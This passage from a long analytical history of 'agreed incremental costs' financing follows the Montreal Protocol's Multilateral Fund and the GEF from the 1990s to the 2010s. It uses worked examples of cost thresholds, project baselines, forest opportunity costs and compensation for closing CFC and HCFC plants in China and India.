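The final test was whether the project eliminated enough of the chemical for the money. The 1993 handbook defined cost-effectiveness as the incremental cost divided by the kilograms saved each year, with each kilogram weighted by the chemical's power to destroy ozone. Because this counts only one year's savings, a figure of $15 would mean that the fund paid $1.50 for each kilogram it kept out of the air if the factory would otherwise have used the same amount for ten more years.

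Donors could count some direct aid to developing countries towards their contributions, and the fund's staff worried early on that such projects might cost far more than anything the committee had approved. The fund's guidelines recommended lists of maximum costs for each type of project. In 1995 the committee went further and applied a cost-effectiveness threshold in each sector to every project submitted from its July meeting onwards, and it asked the agencies to bring projects that cost less than the threshold.

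The hypothetical refrigerator maker can illustrate the whole procedure. It uses 25,000 weighted kilograms of CFCs a year, exports 30 percent of its output to developed countries, and has no foreign owner.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New production line | $500,000 |
| Avoidable upgrade | −$100,000 |
| Extra materials, one year | $60,000 |
| Electricity saved, one year | −$10,000 |
| Incremental cost | $450,000 |
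| Deduction for exports, 20 percent | −$90,000 |
| Eligible grant | $360,000 |
| Cost per kilogram | $14.40 |

If the threshold is $15 a kilogram, the firm passes only because it exports. The committee had decided to use the eligible grant when it tested exporters and partly foreign-owned firms, so an identical factory that sold everything at home would come to $18 a kilogram and fail. That factory could still ask for partial funding, which the committee encouraged, and collect $375,000. If it had chosen hydrocarbons at the same cost, the 35 percent reduction would lower its figure to $11.70 a kilogram, and it could claim the full $450,000.

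The cost per kilogram also depended on which years of use were counted. If the factory's use had grown from 20 to 24 to 31 tonnes, the three-year average would be 25 tonnes and the cost $18 a kilogram. Using the last year alone would reduce the cost to about $14.50.

A single threshold for all sectors would have sent most of the money to the cheapest ones. The committee's reports give the funding and the weighted tonnes for the projects it approved, from which these average costs per kilogram follow:

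| Sector | March to September 1994 | December 1994 to November 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | $0.35 | $2.70 |
| Halons (for fire extinguishers) | $1.48 | $0.92 |
| Foam | $5.06 | $4.71 |
| Solvents | $19.99 | $13.84 |
| Refrigeration | $20.74 | $16.41 |

These figures are averages of approved projects, not thresholds. Refrigeration became cheaper, but the thresholds may not fully explain the drop, because they applied at only the last two of the four meetings in the second period and the mix of factories may have changed. Refrigeration was still the most expensive sector, taking $147 million of the $202 million approved for investment projects in that period. A single threshold of, say, $10 would have delayed much of this work.

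### Small firms

Thresholds were hardest on small firms because a machine's price doesn't fall in proportion to its size. If a workshop needs a $60,000 machine to stop using two tonnes of CFCs a year, the conversion costs $30 a kilogram. That is twice the hypothetical threshold, although the workshop is asking for only a sixth of what the refrigerator maker would get.

In 1994 the committee gave priority to projects that would eliminate the most tonnes, but it also recognised the "significant problems" of small and medium-sized firms and asked the agencies to develop strategies for them. It put large projects first because the fund was short of money, and a million dollars eliminates 200 tonnes a year at $5 a kilogram but only 33 tonnes at $30. On 22 November 1995 the fund had about $1 million available out of a total income of $445 million. Contributing countries still owed $59 million for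 1995 and $53 million for earlier years, and eight former communist countries owed three-quarters of the $53 million.

The opposing argument is that the treaty requires the workshop to stop using CFCs eventually too. If its cost results from complying, the promise to meet "all agreed incremental costs" should cover it. In Nairobi, one representative said he had been assured that projects would not fail for lack of funds, but that experience had shown otherwise. He couldn't see why a project with merit should have to compete for priority.

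The parties partly agreed with him in December 1995. In UNEP's *Annex V*, a list of actions to improve the fund, they declared that all eligible projects would continue to receive funding over time, whatever their relative cost-effectiveness. In principle, the threshold would then affect only when a project was funded. But a small firm might not survive a long wait, and the parties' only remedy for delay was that the committee "could" consider lump-sum payments.

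Small countries had a similar problem. The committee set aside money for countries that used less than 360 tonnes a year, but it didn't give them easier thresholds in the general competition for funds. The Bahamas, Botswana, Mauritius and Sri Lanka asked for more specific help, and the parties responded in UNEP's *Decision VII/25* by requesting training, advice on regulation and other support. This suits countries where the chemicals are scattered among repair shops, since training a hundred mechanics may eliminate more of the chemicals than converting one factory.

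### The proposal from India and Malaysia

Recipients objected both to the rules and to who was making them. Several representatives in Nairobi warned against letting the committee restrict entitlements that the treaty had given the parties, and one wanted the full meeting to decide such questions. The Group of 77 complained of "a multiplication of restrictive criteria". Dasgupta (1994), in *Smelly bargain*, reported that developing countries said they could hardly afford to continue their plans without stronger commitments from donors.

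India and Malaysia proposed to amend the Indicative List. Both had seats on the committee that year, but only the parties could change the list. According to UNEP's *Decision VI/18*, the parties asked a working group open to all of them to examine this and any related proposals at its next meeting. The decision doesn't reproduce the amendment. Judging by the complaints at the same meeting, the two countries probably wanted to widen the costs that the fund would accept or limit the committee's power to narrow them. The proposal evidently failed, since the list kept its 1992 wording.

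The committee adopted many restrictive rules even though developing countries held half its seats. Rejecting the thresholds would not have increased the money available, so the committee would still have had more projects than it could pay for and would have had to ration them in some other way. The recipients may have preferred a published rule to case-by-case refusals.

In 1995 China tried to make the donors bear more of the risk. It proposed that developing countries be required to begin and continue any new controls only when the money and technology had arrived. This would have given recipients much of what the donors refused in 1990, when they removed similar language from the treaty.

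### The first assessments

The parties commissioned a review of the fund in 1994. Its design drew on proposals from the Ozone Secretariat, the United States and Venezuela. According to UNEP's *Report of the Tenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1994), consultants would do the work for no more than $450,000, and a panel of six from Canada, France, the United States, Mexico, India and Mauritius would supervise them. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, also spoke for Greenpeace and the Centre for Science and Environment in India. It asked that the review be independent of the agencies and assess how well the original definition of incremental costs had worked, both environmentally and economically.

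On costs, the consultants recommended that the fund build model projects of different capacities, derive cost norms from them, and then judge each real project on its merits. This would have helped the workshop in the earlier example, because reviewers would have compared it with a model workshop of similar size instead of with every firm in its sector. The parties told the committee to take the recommendation into account when it evaluated its 1995 rules, but did not require the committee to replace the thresholds.

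Several of the parties' other instructions suggest that applicants had trouble predicting what the fund would pay. The parties asked the committee to publish practical examples of how its policies applied and to create standard project outlines, so that fewer projects would need major revision or lose part of their budget during review. They also said that committee members should normally not speak about projects in which they had a direct interest. In 1996 the committee opened its project-review meetings to three observers, one each from environmental groups, industry and universities, but they could not join the discussion.

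*Financing environmental policies in the South* focused on how the two groups of countries had developed and applied the idea of "all agreed incremental costs". It drew five lessons for other treaties, particularly the climate convention, which had similar arrangements.

Any assessment at this stage could cover procedures more fully than results, because few projects were operating. By September 1994 there were only eleven operating investment projects, which had eliminated 951 weighted tonnes. A year later the total was 7,500 tonnes. The agencies had received $422 million for approved activities and had spent $97 million of it, so the calculated costs were still mostly forecasts. The committee ordered agencies to submit a report within six months of the final payment on each project and told the secretariat to organise independent evaluations of a small sample.

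The rules were also less complete for companies that made the chemicals than for those that used them. The parties wanted "firm compensation policies" for the production of CFC substitutes by mid-1996, and the committee put guidelines for the production sector on the agenda of its next meeting.

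## 1991 to 1996: the Global Environment Facility and the problem of the baseline

Governments extended the formula to climate change and biodiversity before they knew how well it worked for refrigerators. They opened the climate and biodiversity conventions for signature at the Rio de Janeiro summit in June 1992. Both conventions provided for funding of "agreed full incremental costs" and made the GEF their interim funding body. The GEF was still in its pilot phase, which was due to end in June 1994, according to a GEF (1993) paper on its future funding. The GEF Evaluation Office later found that the pilot projects had not used incremental cost assessment at all.

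Representatives of 73 states accepted the GEF's founding Instrument in Geneva in March 1994, and it took effect that July, according to the introduction to the *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2011). The GEF originally covered four fields: biodiversity, climate change, international waters and the ozone layer. Its Council tries to decide by consensus. If a member calls for a vote, the *Instrument* requires support from 60 percent of the participating countries and from countries that have given 60 percent of the contributions. Donors who have paid more than 40 percent of the money can therefore block a decision. In the Multilateral Fund, each committee member's vote counts the same, however much its country pays.

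### A baseline made of forecasts

The GEF Evaluation Office found that the formula caused few problems for the ozone projects, because it was fairly easy to establish what a factory would do with and without the treaty. Reviewers could also compare factories by cost per kilogram, but the GEF had no common unit for comparing a power station, a national park and a training course for forestry officials. Many GEF projects paid for training and better institutions, and it was hard to put a precise cost on what a ministry would have learned anyway.

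Suppose a country plans to build a coal-fired power plant that will cost $100 million, including fuel and other lifetime running costs. A cleaner plant that supplies the same electricity would cost $130 million, so the incremental cost is $30 million. To check that figure, the GEF has to know what the country would otherwise have built, which depends on its future energy policy and fuel prices. If the coal plant would have cost $110 million, a difference of 10 percent, the incremental cost falls by a third, to $20 million. If the government would have chosen the cleaner plant anyway to reduce smog, the incremental cost is zero.

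The secretariat of the climate treaty's Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee described this problem in July 1993 in *Approaches to the determination of agreed full incremental costs* (1993). It wrote that baselines were "necessarily hypothetical", so the parties would have to negotiate them. It thought a list of standard costs was impractical where the baseline depended on the country. By December, in a second *Approaches to the Determination of Agreed Full Incremental Costs* (1993), it was more hopeful and suggested model projects for typical substitutions, such as replacing one kind of power plant with another. But it also thought that some of the cheapest ways to cut emissions would involve changing a whole sector's development plan. The baseline would then be a national energy plan, including plants that nobody had designed yet.

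Even a simple product is hard to price years in advance. The GEF prepared a paper on such problems for its workshop in Delhi in February 1993, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. One example in the paper was a country that was to receive the extra cost of an ozone-safe compressor. Calculating that cost in 2010 would require a fair price for the old kind, which would no longer be in production.

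A government can also influence its baseline. Ken King, a senior environmental specialist at the GEF, pointed out at the workshop that a country could get more money for reducing emissions by keeping its fossil fuel subsidies. For example, a coal subsidy that lowers the cost of the baseline plant from $110 million to $100 million raises the country's claim by $10 million. King later admitted that experience did not justify this suspicion. China and Mexico had volunteered to give up the extra years the ozone treaty allowed them.

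### The research programme

The Delhi workshop also started the Program for Measuring Incremental Costs for the Environment (PRINCE), according to Mintzer's *Implementing the framework convention on climate change*, the first of the GEF's working papers on the programme. King wrote several of the early papers. *Incremental Costs for Global Environmental Benefits* (King, 1993), written for the workshop, surveyed the conceptual, analytical and strategic issues. That September he drafted *Incremental Cost as an Input to Operational Decision-Making* (1993), on how the principle should affect project financing decisions. Another working paper by King, *The incremental costs of global environmental benefits*, set out to explain the concept because it was central to both conventions but "not well understood".

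King wanted one broad interpretation that every agency could apply in the same way to every country and all four of the GEF's fields. By August 1994 the programme was planning studies of electricity, city transport, renewable energy, forests and other carbon sinks, adaptation to climate change, and economy-wide costs. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee for a Framework Convention on Climate Change reported that power companies in Latin America had already carried out case studies, and the GEF intended to produce training manuals and software.

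PRINCE dealt with the technical side of incremental costs and left financing policy to others. Its researchers could therefore help establish that the cleaner plant cost $30 million more, but not decide whether the GEF should pay all of it. The GEF Evaluation Office found the climate studies useful because they mostly concerned physical equipment with a known price. The work on biodiversity, land and international waters was less detailed and more hypothetical. The evaluators found no sign of a serious effort to spread the methods after 1999, by which time the programme's trust funds were inactive.

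### Gross or net

Suppose the cleaner power plant also gives the country $12 million in better health from cleaner air, and gives the rest of the world $50 million in avoided climate damage. The gross incremental cost is $30 million, and subtracting the health gains leaves a net incremental cost of $18 million. If the fund pays $18 million, the country pays the other $12 million and gets $12 million in better health, so it is no better off than with the coal plant. If the fund pays the full $30 million, the country is $12 million better off.

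The case for paying only the net cost is that the fund can support more projects. With $180 million, the GEF could support ten such plants at $18 million each, for a global benefit of $500 million, but only six at $30 million each, for a benefit of $300 million. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's July paper noted that some people could regard a local gain at the fund's expense as a "free ride" for the recipient. One argument from the donors' side at the Delhi workshop was that a developing country that took GEF money purely for its own benefit was more or less cheating.

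Jyoti Parikh of the Indira Gandhi Development Research Institute in Bombay objected that reducing carbon dioxide was not a priority for developing countries, and that there would be "no enthusiasm for such projects" if the GEF subtracted the local benefits. In July the climate secretariat similarly argued that, under the net rule, a country has no financial incentive to prefer a project with both local and global benefits to one with the same local benefits alone.

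Her objection matters even to a donor who cares only about the global benefit. The net rule produces $500 million of global benefit only if ten governments accept an offer that leaves them no better off, even though each has to negotiate with the GEF and take a risk on less familiar technology. If only five accept, it produces $250 million, less than the $300 million from six plants under the gross rule. The donors' argument depends on how many countries would take part under each rule, and neither side in Delhi seems to have had an estimate.

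Recipients also faced a shortage of cash. The country has to find $12 million to build the cleaner plant, but the benefit is fewer illnesses, which doesn't provide the cash for construction. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's December paper acknowledged that cleaner projects typically cost more at the start, so the money available for the baseline project would not be enough. It added that other lenders might not supply the rest, however good the project was for the country.

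The GEF's administrator, Ian Johnson, offered a compromise at talks on the biodiversity convention. The GEF would deduct domestic benefits case by case where it could easily put a money value on them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a conference reporting service. Malaysia's representative said "incremental costs" and "global benefits" could not be defined and asked whether the GEF would drop the terms. Johnson replied that the GEF needed the concept as a rule for allocating limited funds.

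The World Bank already interpreted the ozone treaty in a similar way, subtracting direct financial savings but leaving out some or all of the value of environmental, intangible and uncertain benefits. Under this approach the power plant would get close to $30 million, because its local benefit is better health. If the $12 million were saved fuel instead, as in a switch from coal to gas that the Delhi workshop discussed, it would get $18 million. The approach deals with the cash problem because saved fuel frees up money, although usually only after the plant opens. It doesn't fully answer Parikh, because a country whose benefits come as cash still gains nothing by taking part.

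### Who keeps the surplus

The cleaner plant costs $30 million more and produces $62 million in benefits, so the world as a whole gains $32 million, and the payment determines who receives that gain.

| Payment to the country | Country's gain | Rest of the world's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $18 million (net cost) | $0 | $32 million |
| $30 million (gross cost) | $12 million | $20 million |
| $34 million | $16 million | $16 million |
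| $50 million | $32 million | $0 |

The economist Scott Barrett (2000) argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when cooperation produces a total gain, side payments can divide it so that every country is better off than without an agreement. For the power plant, any payment above $18 million and below $50 million would do this. The net cost is at the bottom of that range, and the gross cost is higher only because this plant has local benefits. A plant with no local benefits would have equal gross and net costs, and its owner would gain nothing under either rule.

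*The Biodiversity Bargaining Problem*, a later economics paper, criticises incremental cost payments for this reason. It calls them an "extreme point contract", meaning one at the edge of the possible bargains, and faults them for ignoring what developing countries contribute to the surplus. The donors could reply that they are only making sure the recipient doesn't lose by helping, not buying anything from it. That reply is more convincing for a country that has promised to act than for one that is free to refuse.

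Barrett thought dividing the gains was easier than enforcing the agreement, because no authority can make rich countries pay. Suppose ten of them would each gain $5 million from the cleaner plant, but each would prefer that the others paid for it. At a price of $18 million, any four could split the bill and pay $4.5 million each, slightly less than they gain. At $30 million, six would only break even, so it would take seven to come out ahead. A higher price for the recipient therefore requires more donors to keep contributing, which is a practical reason, separate from fairness, to prefer a lower one.

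Barrett concluded that when countries must enforce an agreement themselves, compensating payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation they can sustain. In his view, the ozone payments mainly changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay poor countries to cut theirs. Barrett (1994) had reached a similar result in *The biodiversity supergame*, which modelled conservation payments. Under some assumptions, an agreement to pay incremental costs only wrote down what countries would have done anyway. Under others it achieved full cooperation, but the net benefits were only slightly larger than without it.

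### The 1996 policy

The GEF's secretariat presented a first framework for calculating incremental costs to the Council in November 1994. The Council asked for flexibility the following May, and the final version, the GEF Council's *Incremental Costs* (1996), is dated 29 February 1996. The GEF Evaluation Office summarises the six items that every project proposal had to include. For the power plant they would look like this:

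1. The country's development goals and baseline. It needs electricity and would build the $100 million coal plant.
2. The global environmental objective. The project would avoid carbon dioxide that the coal plant would emit.
3. The alternative. The proposal justifies the cleaner plant as the least expensive way to supply the electricity and avoid the emissions.
4. The scope of the analysis, or "system boundary". The applicant decides whether to count only the plant or also, for example, a coal mine that would lose a customer.
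5. The costs. A table gives $130 million for the alternative, $100 million for the baseline and $30 million for the difference, all in present values, along with the domestic and global benefits.
6. The process of agreement. The proposal explains how the applicant reached agreement with the country's technical experts and authorities.

The policy also required the baseline to serve national goals, be technically feasible and economically attractive, and be realistic to finance. The country should still follow it if the GEF money never arrived. The policy gave preference to baselines from existing national or sectoral plans over ones that applicants prepared for the GEF. This would save work and make it harder to invent a dirty project and then claim for a clean one. But a genuine national plan can still be wrong about what the country will do, particularly if it depends on money that the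 country hasn't raised.

The baseline also had to be "environmentally reasonable". The Council had wanted the GEF to apply this requirement so that it didn't penalise countries for progressive policies. Suppose one country has passed a strict smoke law, so the cheapest plant it can legally build costs $120 million. It can claim only $10 million for the $130 million plant, while a neighbour without such a law can claim $30 million. If the GEF rejected the neighbour's baseline as unreasonable and assumed some smoke control, the two grants would be closer. That would be fairer to the first country, but the neighbour's baseline would then depend on a judgment about what it should do instead of a forecast of what it would do. The GEF never defined "environmentally reasonable", so applicants couldn't know which baselines it would reject.

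The policy mostly adopted Parikh's position on domestic benefits, which were "not to be subtracted from incremental costs". The alternative had to provide the same domestic benefits as the baseline, but nobody had to put a money value on them. The power plant would therefore qualify for the full $30 million. Still, the idea that the GEF shouldn't pay for any local benefits persisted, and the evaluators later called it one of the main confusions in applying the policy.

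Unlike the ozone treaty's parties, the GEF did not list eligible costs. The biodiversity convention called for such a list, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that a working group had asked the convention's secretariat to prepare one. The GEF refused on the grounds that a list could mislead applicants, because only the incremental part of any expense qualifies. This is consistent with the formula, but without a list each applicant had to argue its case from the beginning. A decade later, the Council concluded that the resulting calculations added nothing to the quality of projects.

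### Projects that pay for themselves

Some projects are good for the global environment and also save the country money. Suppose a city switches from ordinary light bulbs to efficient ones, which cost $11 million more at the start but save $2 million a year in electricity for ten years. Money next year is worth less than money now, so an analyst has to discount the savings. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, they are worth about $12.3 million today. The net incremental cost is minus $1.3 million, so the city would get no grant under the net rule.

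The climate secretariat saw this as a serious drawback. The "best" projects, with the largest benefits, would be ineligible, and other lenders might not finance them either. If a development bank did pay for the bulbs, the international community would get lower emissions for nothing. The secretariat called this a "free ride", the reverse of the complaint about recipients. In its December paper, the secretariat suggested loans on easy terms for such projects, or help finding other investors.

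The discount rate can determine whether a project qualifies for a grant. At 15 percent, the electricity savings are worth only about $10 million, so the bulbs have a net cost of $1 million and qualify. At 5 percent, the savings are worth $15.4 million, and the project is even further from qualifying. Some analysts wanted a low rate for climate projects out of concern for future generations, but here a low rate would make a grant harder to get. The secretariat favoured the rates used for other development projects, because the calculation didn't put a value on global benefits in the distant future.

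Nobody has bought the bulbs yet, perhaps because families lack the cash, shops don't stock them, or buyers doubt that they last ten years. If it takes another $3 million to test the bulbs, advertise them and train shopkeepers, the net cost at a 10 percent discount rate becomes $1.7 million and the project qualifies. The secretariat noted that including the costs of risk, information and market development could make apparently profitable projects eligible.

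This can be a more accurate account of what the switch costs, since people can't obtain the saving without a $3 million campaign. But it can also help applicants reach the answer they want, because the risk a family takes when it buys an unfamiliar bulb has no documented cost. The difficulty remained under the 1996 policy, which protected domestic benefits from subtraction but still subtracted money that a country saved on activities the project made unnecessary, which could include generating the extra electricity.

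### Forests and forgone farmland

The formula is harder to apply to conservation, where the main cost is often the income people give up. Suppose farmers would otherwise clear 10,000 hectares of forest and earn $1 million a year from the land after expenses. Guards to protect the forest cost $200,000 a year. The incremental cost is $200,000 a year if the GEF counts only spending on the project, and $1.2 million if it also counts the opportunity cost, which is the farm income the country gives up.

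The climate secretariat became less definite about such losses during 1993. In July it wrote that the calculation should cover indirect costs where appropriate, so that no significant economic effect was missed. By December, it was up to governments to decide whether and how to count "indirect, induced or opportunity costs". In 1994, the biodiversity convention's negotiators recognised that the formula might be harder to apply in their field, because of uncertainty about how ecosystems work and how people affect them.

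The 1996 policy required incremental costs to include opportunity costs. But it also favoured relying on spending that people could identify and monitor, partly because this avoided controversial ways of calculating opportunity costs and made agreement more likely. The GEF Evaluation Office found that, in practice, the calculations covered the short-term costs of the project, not the future economic burden or the opportunity cost to the country. On that basis, the country would receive $200,000 a year for the forest while giving up $1 million.

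The policy's requirement to preserve domestic benefits offered a way around this. Suppose that irrigating existing farms costs $700,000 a year and raises their income by $1 million. The project could then pay $900,000 a year for both the guards and the irrigation, all of which an auditor can check, and the country would have the same farm income as under the baseline. This in effect turns giving up farmland into a switch between farming methods, whose cost can be calculated with the formula.

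This works only if a substitute exists and costs less than the donors are willing to pay. The farmers who get irrigation may also not be the ones who would have cleared the forest. The policy stated that good project design would deal with such effects but did not explain how. If there is no substitute, somebody has to estimate the lost income directly, and that depends on crop prices, soil quality and how much forest the farmers would have cleared. If they would have cleared only half, the loss is $500,000 a year instead of $1 million.

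The government has a reason to say that it would have cleared all the land. *The Biodiversity Bargaining Problem* goes further, arguing that threatening to destroy biodiversity is a rational response to a contract that leaves developing countries none of the surplus. In its model, rich countries have the technology and poor countries have the genetic resources, and biotechnology needs both. The ability to destroy the resources gives poor countries real bargaining power. The paper considers this result consistent with negotiations over conservation in Latin America.

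The Multilateral Fund had limited a similar incentive in 1995 by refusing to pay to convert CFC equipment installed after a cut-off date. A cut-off date does little for forests, because a government can threaten to clear land without installing anything first.

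## 1997 to 2015: paying producers to stop

Unlike a factory that uses CFCs, a plant that makes them may have nothing else to sell. The Indicative List let the Multilateral Fund pay such plants to close but did not specify how to calculate the payment.

The fund had a reason to pay CFC producers as well as the factories that used CFCs. Each factory it converted stopped buying CFCs, which could leave producers with spare capacity. They could then cut their prices, making conversion less attractive to their remaining customers. The treaty also limited production directly. Developing countries had to freeze their CFC output in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end almost all of it by 2010. China had become the largest producer after developed countries closed their own plants in 1996, according to *A contribution to avert*, an article on the website of the Brazilian environmental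 group Pick-upau. China's output peaked at 55,000 tonnes in 1998.

### What a closed plant is worth

A closure claim starts with lost profit, adds the cost of shutting down and subtracts whatever the owner can still use or sell:

**claim = present value of lost profit + workers' compensation + dismantling − value of reusable plant**

To find the present value, an accountant estimates the profit for each year the plant would have run and discounts the later years. If the yearly profit is constant, the plant has *n* years left and the discount rate is *r*, the calculation is:

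**present value = yearly profit × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r**

Profit here means cash earnings before deducting the plant's original cost. The owner would have recovered that cost from those earnings, so a claim for lost earnings can't also include the unrecovered investment.

The following figures are invented. A CFC plant in 1999 can make 8,000 tonnes a year but has recently sold only 5,000 a year. Its owner and the fund agree on how much the fund should pay for workers and dismantling, but they disagree about nearly everything else.

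| Item | Owner's figure | Fund's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | 8,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |
| Profit per tonne | $500 | $300 |
| Years left | 15 | 11 |
| Discount rate | 8 percent | 12 percent |
| Lost profit, present value | $34.2 million | $8.9 million |
| Workers' compensation | $2 million | $2 million |
| Dismantling | $1 million | $1 million |
| Tanks and other equipment for reuse | $0 | −$2 million |
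| Claim | $37.2 million | $9.9 million |

None of the owner's assumptions is absurd. A growing economy might have filled the spare capacity, and CFC prices might have risen as other producers closed. The fund can reply that the plant has never sold 8,000 tonnes, and that prices might fall as customers convert. Replacing the owner's figures with the fund's one at a time, from the top of the table down, reduces the estimated lost profit by $12.8 million for lower sales, $8.6 million for lower profit per tonne, and about $2 million each for the shorter life and the higher discount rate.

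An audit can narrow the gap a good deal, because engineers can measure capacity and accountants can check past sales and costs. In March 1998 the Executive Committee approved $600,000 for technical audits of CFC plants, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Tenth Meeting of the Parties* (1998). A country first had to submit satisfactory production data in an agreed format. But an audit can't establish future prices or settle which baseline to use.

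The owner counts fifteen years because, without the treaty, the plant would run until it wore out. The fund counts eleven, ending in 2010, when the treaty would have closed the plant anyway. But if the baseline includes the treaty, the fund should also reduce the expected sales from 2005, when the country had to halve its output. The promise to meet the costs of compliance supports the owner's baseline, since a country can't claim the cost of complying if the baseline already includes compliance.

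Even in the owner's baseline, it is unclear how to treat customers whom the fund has paid to convert. A refrigerator maker claims for switching to a new coolant, and the CFC maker claims for the sales it loses as a result. The two firms have separate losses, so paying both isn't necessarily double counting. But if the CFC maker also sells the new coolant, its profit on the substitute should be deducted from its claim. If another company in the same country sells it, the country loses less than the CFC maker does.

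### One sum for a whole country

A subgroup of the committee was still negotiating guidelines for closure compensation in November 1998. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999), the committee agreed in March 1999 to pay China $150 million over ten years to reduce and then close its entire CFC production capacity. That November it approved $82 million over ten years for India, under an agreement the two sides had reached on 1 October.

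China and India sat on the six-member subgroup that proposed the agreements, along with Brazil, Canada, Italy and the United States. In 1995 the parties had adopted a rule that members should normally stay silent on projects in which they had a direct interest. That rule suits a grant to one factory, which others can assess by published criteria, but it is hard to apply when the recipient is a government negotiating payment for a whole industry.

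The committee had tried a similar approach with halons, the chemicals in fire extinguishers. In November 1997 it approved $62 million in principle for China's whole halon sector, with yearly payments that depended on adequate progress. For CFCs, it let China submit an "innovative project proposal" informally before the final audit data arrived. It also kept the audit consultant to advise the subgroup during the negotiations. The audits evidently informed the negotiations, but the committee did not wait for a price based on them.

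A lump sum lets the two sides agree on a total without agreeing on any item in it. The owner and the fund in the invented example might settle on $20 million even if the owner still expected fifteen years of profit and the fund expected eleven. The owner would accept less than its estimated loss if it expected to have to close by 2010 even without the money. The fund would pay more than its estimate if it feared the country would miss the deadline and invoke the treaty's procedure for countries that had received too little help.

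However, outsiders can't check the price. UNEP's 1999 report gives the two totals but doesn't break them down into profits, workers and dismantling. Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000) described India's grant as compensation for the losses producers would incur in meeting annual production ceilings, and said it included a technical assistance programme. The grant therefore paid for lost business as well as dismantling equipment, though the share of each is unclear.

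As a rough comparison, China's $150 million comes to about $2.70 per kilogram of its peak yearly output, 55,000 tonnes in 1998. India's $82 million comes to about $3.63 per kilogram of its 1999 production ceiling of 22,588 tonnes. Both are well below the $16.41 per weighted kilogram that the fund had recently paid on average to convert refrigerator makers, but paying a producer to stop doesn't replace paying its customers to convert.

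India gave up more for its higher price, so the price is not clear evidence of overpayment. Its agreement covered the complete closure of CFC production "and eventually HCFC production capacity". CFC and HCFC production use similar equipment, and a producer that can switch to HCFCs loses less by giving up CFCs. On its face, the agreement paid India once for giving up both, whereas China negotiated a second payment for HCFCs fourteen years later.

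Paying over ten years also made the closures affordable and gave the fund some control. In November 1999 the fund had less than $20 million available, too little to pay either country in full. The two agreements together averaged $23 million a year, about 15 percent of that year's pledges. The delay made the money worth less to the recipients. If China had received $150 million in ten equal annual payments, starting at once, they would have been worth about $101 million in 1999 at a discount rate of 10 percent.

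### Whether the plants stayed closed

China banned most CFC production from 1 July 2007, two and a half years before the treaty's deadline. Companies had to demolish the equipment by 15 August or face punishment, according to Reuters' *China moves to outlaw CFCs* (2007). Closing five plants near Shanghai cut the country's output to about 550 tonnes, 1 percent of the 1998 peak. Pick-upau's article says the remaining output was for asthma inhalers and similar devices. The World Bank (2014) later said the closures contributed directly to worldwide compliance with the treaty. The bank had managed the project, so it was partly judging its own work, but the fall in reported output is large enough to support the claim.

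Demolition is fairly easy to verify because an inspector can see whether a reactor is still there. The committee had already decided in 1998 that conversion projects could not go ahead until the firm had listed the equipment to be destroyed and promised to destroy it. If a plant had been ordered to stop production but left standing, it would have needed repeated inspections, and the owner could have restarted it when prices rose.

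In 2009 the parties asked the committee to consider letting China and India make pharmaceutical-grade CFCs within authorised limits, despite their agreements to stop production. Patients still needed inhalers, and nobody had found a substitute for every use in time. The committee agreed changes to both agreements the following April, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010). A payment to stop an activity has to deal with such exceptions, and each one gives inspectors more to check, since CFCs made for inhalers could also be used in refrigerators.

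A more serious problem came from plants that had never been part of the agreement. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) told the treaty's parties that it had surveyed 21 companies in ten provinces of one country. Eighteen confirmed that CFC-11 was their main agent for making insulating foam and said this was common in the industry. Investigators later found illegal production in China.

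The survey was small and EIA may have sought out likely offenders, so it can't show what share of the industry was breaking the rules. But independent atmospheric measurements supported its findings. The fund had paid to close known factories and could verify that they were gone, but closing them didn't prevent somebody else from secretly building a small plant and selling to customers who still wanted a cheap foaming agent. Scientists discovered the problem because CFC-11 escapes into the air and stays there for decades, so they can measure it without the producer's permission.

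### Surplus capacity and the HCFC agreement

HCFCs had replaced CFCs in many factories and then became the next chemicals to eliminate. In 2009 the committee reconvened its production subgroup to work towards a decision on closing HCFC plants, according to UNEP. In 2013 it agreed to give China up to $385 million to end production by 2030, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) puts the figure at $380 million. Spread over the 17 years to 2030, the higher sum is about $23 million a year, nearly the same as the two CFC agreements together had averaged.

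The money also paid for retiring capacity that China wasn't using. An idle production line earns no profit, so a calculation based on current sales would value its closure at close to zero. Its owner might argue that it had expected demand to grow, but the fund had a stronger reason of its own to pay. If half of a country's plants close and the rest have spare lines, the rest can take over the lost sales, and total output may not fall.

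But paying for unused capacity rewards producers who built too much of it, and gives others a reason to do the same before the next negotiation. A cut-off date limits this, and the committee had set one for foam makers that used HCFCs in certain imported chemical mixtures, restricting eligibility to firms established before 21 September 2007. Producers can still anticipate such dates. The fund had agreed to pay for CFC closures fourteen years before the HCFC agreement, so HCFC producers could expect it to pay again.

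HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, is both a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as the coating on non-stick pans. The treaty does not limit its use as a raw material, because making the plastic consumes the chemical. A plant could take money for closing its refrigerant business and then sell the same chemical to plastics makers, losing only the difference in profit between the two markets. The agreement requires China to dismantle production lines that make HCFCs only for uses the treaty limits, and to ensure that funded plants don't switch to selling HCFCs as raw material.

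That condition covers the funded plants, but others may go on making raw material, and an inspector at the factory gate can't tell from the chemical itself where it is going. The Environmental Investigation Agency noted in 2025 that HCFC production in developing countries had exceeded consumption every year since 2014. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so for developing countries as a group, the gap should consist of net exports to developed countries, which now use very little. Buyers of a closure need to explain such a gap, though it could also come from errors or differences in reporting and isn't proof of cheating.

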